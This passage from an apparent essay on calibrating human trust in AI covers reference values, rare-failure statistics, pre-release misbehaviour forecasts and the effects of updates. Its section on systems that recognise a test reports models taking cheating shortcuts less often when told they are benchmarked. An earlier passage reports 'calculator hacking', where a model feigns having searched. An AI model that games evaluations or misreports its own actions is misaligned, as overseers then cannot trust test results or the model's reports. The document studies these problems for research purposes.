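| Likes the interface | 84% | 84% | 0 | 0 | +24 points |
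| Studies the results but is pessimistic | 64% | 40% | −24 points | −20 points | −20 points |

Before the change, a measure of calibration could not distinguish the first two users. The test shows that, of the two, only the first user's trust depended on the assistant's performance. But the pessimist's trust responds most, so by this test it is the most warranted, even though it is 20 points too low throughout. The test measures something close to Lee and See's resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes. Checking whether the level of trust is also correct still requires a reference value.

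The formal definition is easier to satisfy than the test suggests, because it requires only that some theoretically possible change in the system's capability would change the user's trust. Even the user who likes the interface would probably lose trust if the assistant began to produce nonsense, so almost anyone's trust could count as warranted. Researchers should therefore report the size of the change in the system along with the change in trust.

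The test also depends on what users can see. Someone who bases their trust on last month's results has a good reason for it, but cannot react to a change until new results arrive. Weakening a system may make it slower or its writing clumsier, and users might react to that rather than to its mistakes. A comparison group that keeps using the original system would help separate the effect of the change from ordinary drift in trust.

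Some earlier experiments come close to this test. Operators' trust fell when Lee and Moray introduced faults, so performance was at least one cause of trust. In Okamura and Yamada's experiment, a storm had no such clear effect on participants who received no warning. But that study recorded choices rather than trust, so some participants may have trusted the drone less and used it anyway.

### Betrayal and responsibility

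Researchers using a formal measure can count deception as a loss, specify honesty in a contract and test whether trust depends on that honesty. However, the measure cannot represent the difference between a merely bad outcome and one in which somebody has wronged the user.

Suppose a user is 99% sure that conversations with a health chatbot will stay private, but they become public. In one version, a criminal breaks in despite the company's careful precautions. In another, the company promised privacy and sold the conversations. The user's expectation and the outcome are the same in both, so the expectation error is the same too. But only in the second has the company broken its promise, giving the user a reason to feel betrayed. A researcher could assign a larger loss to the second version to record how much the user minds, but this would not establish that the company was to blame.

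For someone deciding whether to use the chatbot again, blame matters mainly as evidence. A company that has sold conversations once may do so again, and may have treated the users of its other products the same way. A model of trust can include this by lowering the estimated chance that any of the company's products will keep conversations private. Blame matters in its own right when people have to decide who should apologise, pay compensation or change their behaviour, because better predictions don't settle those questions.

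Checking on a trusted person can also damage the relationship, but this concern seems less important for AI. Baier calls trust a fragile plant that may not survive an inspection of its roots. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who trusts a driver to go straight home, then secretly follows the car all the way to make sure. If an AI system has no feelings to hurt, checking its answers takes only the user's time and effort, so there is no reason to avoid it for the sake of trust.

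Responsibility still matters, but it falls on people. Jacovi and colleagues hold that AI has no real intent, and treat trust in its developer as trust between people, which their definitions do not cover. Wentworth's idea of a contract also suits developers better than software, because a company has reason to avoid being sued or losing a paying customer. A customer who feels betrayed by the shopping assistant should therefore complain about the company that built it to maximise commissions.

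## When there is no fixed behaviour to compare expectations with

Jacovi and colleagues ask researchers to specify the contract that a person trusts an AI system to keep. To measure calibration, researchers then need a reference value for how well the system keeps that contract. If people disagree about what counts as a right answer, there may be no such value. Even when there is one, it can mislead researchers, because the worst failures may be too rare to have happened yet, or because the system may behave differently in use than in tests.

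### Small worlds and large worlds

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol argue that researchers apply trust calibration to many decisions it does not suit. They use a distinction from decision theory between small and large worlds. In a small world, a person can list everything that might happen and its consequences, and either knows the probabilities, as in roulette, or could find them out, as with a loaded die. In a large world, the person cannot make this list, because the information is unobtainable or changes at random. An 18-year-old choosing a career is in a large world, since some of the jobs open to them at 50 do not exist yet. The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of expected utility theory, thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory to large worlds.

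In Benk and Sokol's main example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. But the left path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. A measure of calibration would record no error, because the hiker trusted the tool on a question it answered correctly.

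According to Benk and Sokol, calibration assumes a known truth, a stable benchmark and a fixed framing of the decision. In their example of a hiker choosing between two paths, it is easy to establish which path is shorter, but they consider it unanswerable which path would have spared the hiker a head injury. The example is weak support for their point, because measures of calibration need only rates over many cases. Nobody can know what would have happened to this hiker on the other path, but a mountain rescue service might know that 1 in 500 hikers gets hurt on the left path in a storm and 1 in 2,000 on the right. The assumption fails more seriously when there are no similar cases to count, or when people disagree about what counts as success.

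The benchmark is unstable if the AI changes what the user wants. Suppose 100 people ask an assistant whether to take a better-paid job with longer hours. By the goals they wrote down beforehand, its advice is good for 60 of them. During the conversation many come to care more about pay, and by their new goals the advice is good for 84. A user who expected an 84% chance of good advice is perfectly calibrated by the new goals but 24 points too trusting by the old ones, and more data on outcomes would not settle which goals to use. A researcher could report both figures and say which goals each one uses. The difference between them would show how much the change in people's goals affected the result.

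The framing is the set of goals, options and consequences that the person considers. The hiker could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone more experienced. Benk and Sokol, drawing on work by Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, classify following a recommendation as delegating, which is one strategy for coping with uncertainty. Another is to take small steps, such as walking a little way down one path and coming back if it looks bad. Calibration helps the hiker judge whether the tool is reliable enough to follow, but not whether delegating was a sensible strategy or whether they were choosing between the right options.

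### Whether a better formula would help

One reply is that calibration only needs a better formalisation. For example, a researcher using Guo and colleagues' decision-theoretic framework could give a head injury a large negative payoff and add waiting and turning back as options. Benk and Sokol answer that the framework assumes known payoffs, Bayesian updating and an optimal benchmark, which are the small-world assumptions they are questioning. They say the hard part is listing the options and possible outcomes, and that the choice is nearly trivial after that.

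They have a similar disagreement with Hullman and colleagues. They agree that experiments often leave the decision problem unclear, but object to treating studies without a utility-based standard as merely descriptive, because they think this rules out the decisions of most interest.

Their answer works against anyone who presents a formula as a complete account of good decisions. It is weaker against a researcher who formalises only part of a decision, since the hiker still benefits from knowing how often the tool is right about distances. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is valuable for well-defined questions, but object to using it as a general-purpose standard. They would judge decisions by how well the process served the person's goals, though they admit that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice successful. They propose three levels at which AI might help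 (choosing an option, choosing a strategy and structuring the decision) without offering a way to score them. A researcher who gave up calibration in large worlds would therefore not yet have a measure to replace it.

A measure can state its domain, such as "distances on marked trails", and give no score outside it. Where experts disagree about the answers, it can give a range. For example, if a panel of doctors unanimously accepts 70 of an assistant's 100 answers, unanimously rejects 10 and splits over the other 20, the success rate is between 70% and 90%, depending on how one counts the disputed answers. A user who expects 84% is within that range and can't be called wrong, but one who expects 95% is at least 5 points too high.

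### Failures that nobody has seen yet

Other questions have clear answers, but the system gets them wrong so rarely that its failure rate is unknown. For example, an assistant may have made 300 payments for a user without sending any to the wrong account. If the observed failure rate of zero is the reference value, a user who thinks the assistant can never fail counts as perfectly calibrated.

Statisticians handle this with an upper bound. If each payment independently has a probability p of going wrong, the chance of n payments in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

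(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 payments the bound is 0.99%. An assistant that sent 1 payment in 100 to the wrong account would still get through 300 payments without a mistake about one time in twenty. Rearranging the formula gives the number of clean trials needed to rule out a given failure rate:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 100 a day |
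|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 30 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 300 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 8.2 years |

A single failure along the way would raise the last requirement to about 474,000 trials.

These differences matter when failures are expensive. If each correct payment saves the user a dollar's worth of time and each wrong one costs $10,000, the assistant is worth using only if it fails less than about once in 10,000 payments. After 300 correct payments, its failure rate could still be 1%, and the user would then lose an average of about $99 per payment.

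A beta distribution doesn't solve the problem. Someone who starts by thinking every success rate is equally likely will expect 1 failure in 302 after the 300 payments. Someone who already believes such failures are very rare, and so starts with α at 99,999 and β at 1, will expect 1 in 100,300. Both have updated correctly on the same evidence, but their estimates differ by a factor of more than 300 because the evidence is too weak to outweigh their starting beliefs.

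A measure could instead report the bound and compare expectations with the whole range. A user who expects 95% of payments to go through correctly is undertrusting the assistant by at least 4 points, because its success rate is probably above 99%. A user who expects 99.999% may be right or a point too high, so the measure should not classify that user's trust. The report should also state the domain, because the formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future ones. For example, 300 payments to the same landlord are poor evidence about a payment to a new supplier.

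Companies with millions of users can collect much more evidence. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI estimates a new model's rate of misbehaviour. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and used another model to count the bad replies. After release, they compared these forecasts with what the new model did in real conversations.

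The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they think engineers could reduce. For now, a reference value from this method should come with a range of at least a factor of five in each direction.

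The simulation was also more accurate for only 11 of 20 types of misbehaviour than a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each type would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. It did better where it was most needed, on the types whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was more accurate for 8 of those 11.

Even at this scale, very rare failures are likely to go undetected. OpenAI's researchers could detect a new type of misbehaviour only at rates of about 0.003% or higher, which matches the formula above for 100,000 clean replies. They point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at all would be about 10%. They suggest sampling more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for this bias. But old conversations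 may contain nothing that would trigger a failure caused by a new model's new abilities.

### Systems that recognise a test

More trials will not help predict how a system behaves in real use if it behaves differently in trials. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it describes as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards against misuse in Fable (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. Anthropic said that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

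Anthropic also looked for signs of this awareness in the model's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this influence a real choice, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. These figures come from Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Nobody can correct the test results for this effect without such an estimate.

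A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, another 2026 model, could apparently tell tests from real use in most cases, but that this ability had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

An outside test of Fable 5.2 found a larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the line added, the share of attempts in which Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's share hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 therefore did the task honestly 93% of the time with the line and 66% without it, so a user who expected 90% would be 3 points too low by the first figure and 24 points too high by the second.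 The result is tentative, since it comes from a couple of days' work and one artificial task, and it does not show how large the gap is in ordinary use.

Tests can also make a system look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models they tested handled these situations worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling the agents that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for had a large effect, and their success rate moved in opposite directions depending on whether the explanation was correct.

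For example, a model that meets a blocked command might mistake a test of respect for limits for a test of persistence. This could also explain why the extra line affected Fable 5.2, because the line stated both that there was a benchmark and what it measured. Whatever the cause, researchers cannot lower every test score by a few points to be safe, because some systems' scores should be raised instead.

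Making tests more like real use removes many of the clues that they are tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations, it labelled about 99% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and 5% of simulated ones. However, the method works best with user conversations that only the developer can access. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent OpenAI data.

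A calibration measure can report results from tests and real use separately, or use a range wide enough to cover both. If an assistant succeeds on 84% of tests and 74% of checked real tasks, a user who expects 84% may be overtrusting it by 10 points, and a report that gave only the test figure would hide this. Sometimes a reference value should be made less favourable because the evidence for it has weakened. Anthropic did this for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 when it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low" instead of "very low", attributing the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

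### Expectations after an update

Users form expectations from experience with one version of a system, and an update can suddenly make those expectations wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) treats trust as a mental model of which inputs an AI will get right. It examines how developers can update a system without contradicting what users have learned.

An update can cause harm even if it makes the system more accurate overall. Suppose the user in the hundred-task example has learned to hand over the routine tasks and do the unusual ones alone, with 70% success. An update then makes the assistant slightly worse at routine tasks and much better at unusual ones:

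| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's success on routine tasks | 95% | 90% |
| Assistant's success on unusual tasks | 40% | 80% |
| Right answers if the assistant does everything | 84 | 88 |
| Right answers if the user does the unusual tasks | 90 | 86 |

The assistant now gets four more tasks right in every hundred, but a user who uses it the same way as before ends up with four more wrong. Their expectations are now 5 points too high on routine tasks and 40 points too low on unusual ones. Because they no longer give the assistant unusual tasks, they may never find out that it has improved.

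Even if users tried to revise their expectations after the update, old evidence would slow them down. If the assistant got 16 of the next 20 unusual tasks right, a beta distribution that still included the 8 successes and 12 failures from before the update would put the assistant's success rate at 60%. Restarting the count after the update would give 77%, much closer to the true 80%.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which real users often kept trusting an AI when an update made it worse. It also cites evidence that just telling people about an update can help restore their trust after failures. But if the update did not fix the problem, the announcement would encourage people to repeat the mistake of trusting the AI.

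Users sometimes notice unannounced changes. *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) mentions Reddit discussions about apparent changes in suggestions from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and a backlash against updates that changed how the companion chatbot Replika talked. These complaints come from people who spotted a difference, so they cannot show how many others missed it. A change of tone is also easier to notice than a small rise in errors. According to research cited in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), people who get little feedback on an AI's performance fall back on rules of thumb that can lead them to rely on it too much or too little.

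A reference value should have an expiry date as well as a version number. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within one model's lifetime than between successive models, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI had changed the models' instructions during these periods, which may explain part of the variation. A useful label might read "95% on routine tasks, version 3, measured in November, check again after any update or in three months".

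Retesting an assistant takes time. A researcher might test 20 routine tasks after each update and investigate if the assistant fails three or more. This check would detect a fall in the success rate from 95% to 90% only about a third of the time, and would raise a false alarm after about 8% of updates that left the rate at 95%. A live monitor that estimates trustworthiness during use could collect evidence faster, if it can recognise failures.

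Frequent updates may not leave enough time to collect the necessary evidence about rare failures. If the payment assistant is updated every month and each update restarts the count, a user who makes 100 payments a day can never collect the 29,956 failure-free trials needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The user could carry over results from earlier versions, but only by assuming that the updates did not affect this type of failure.
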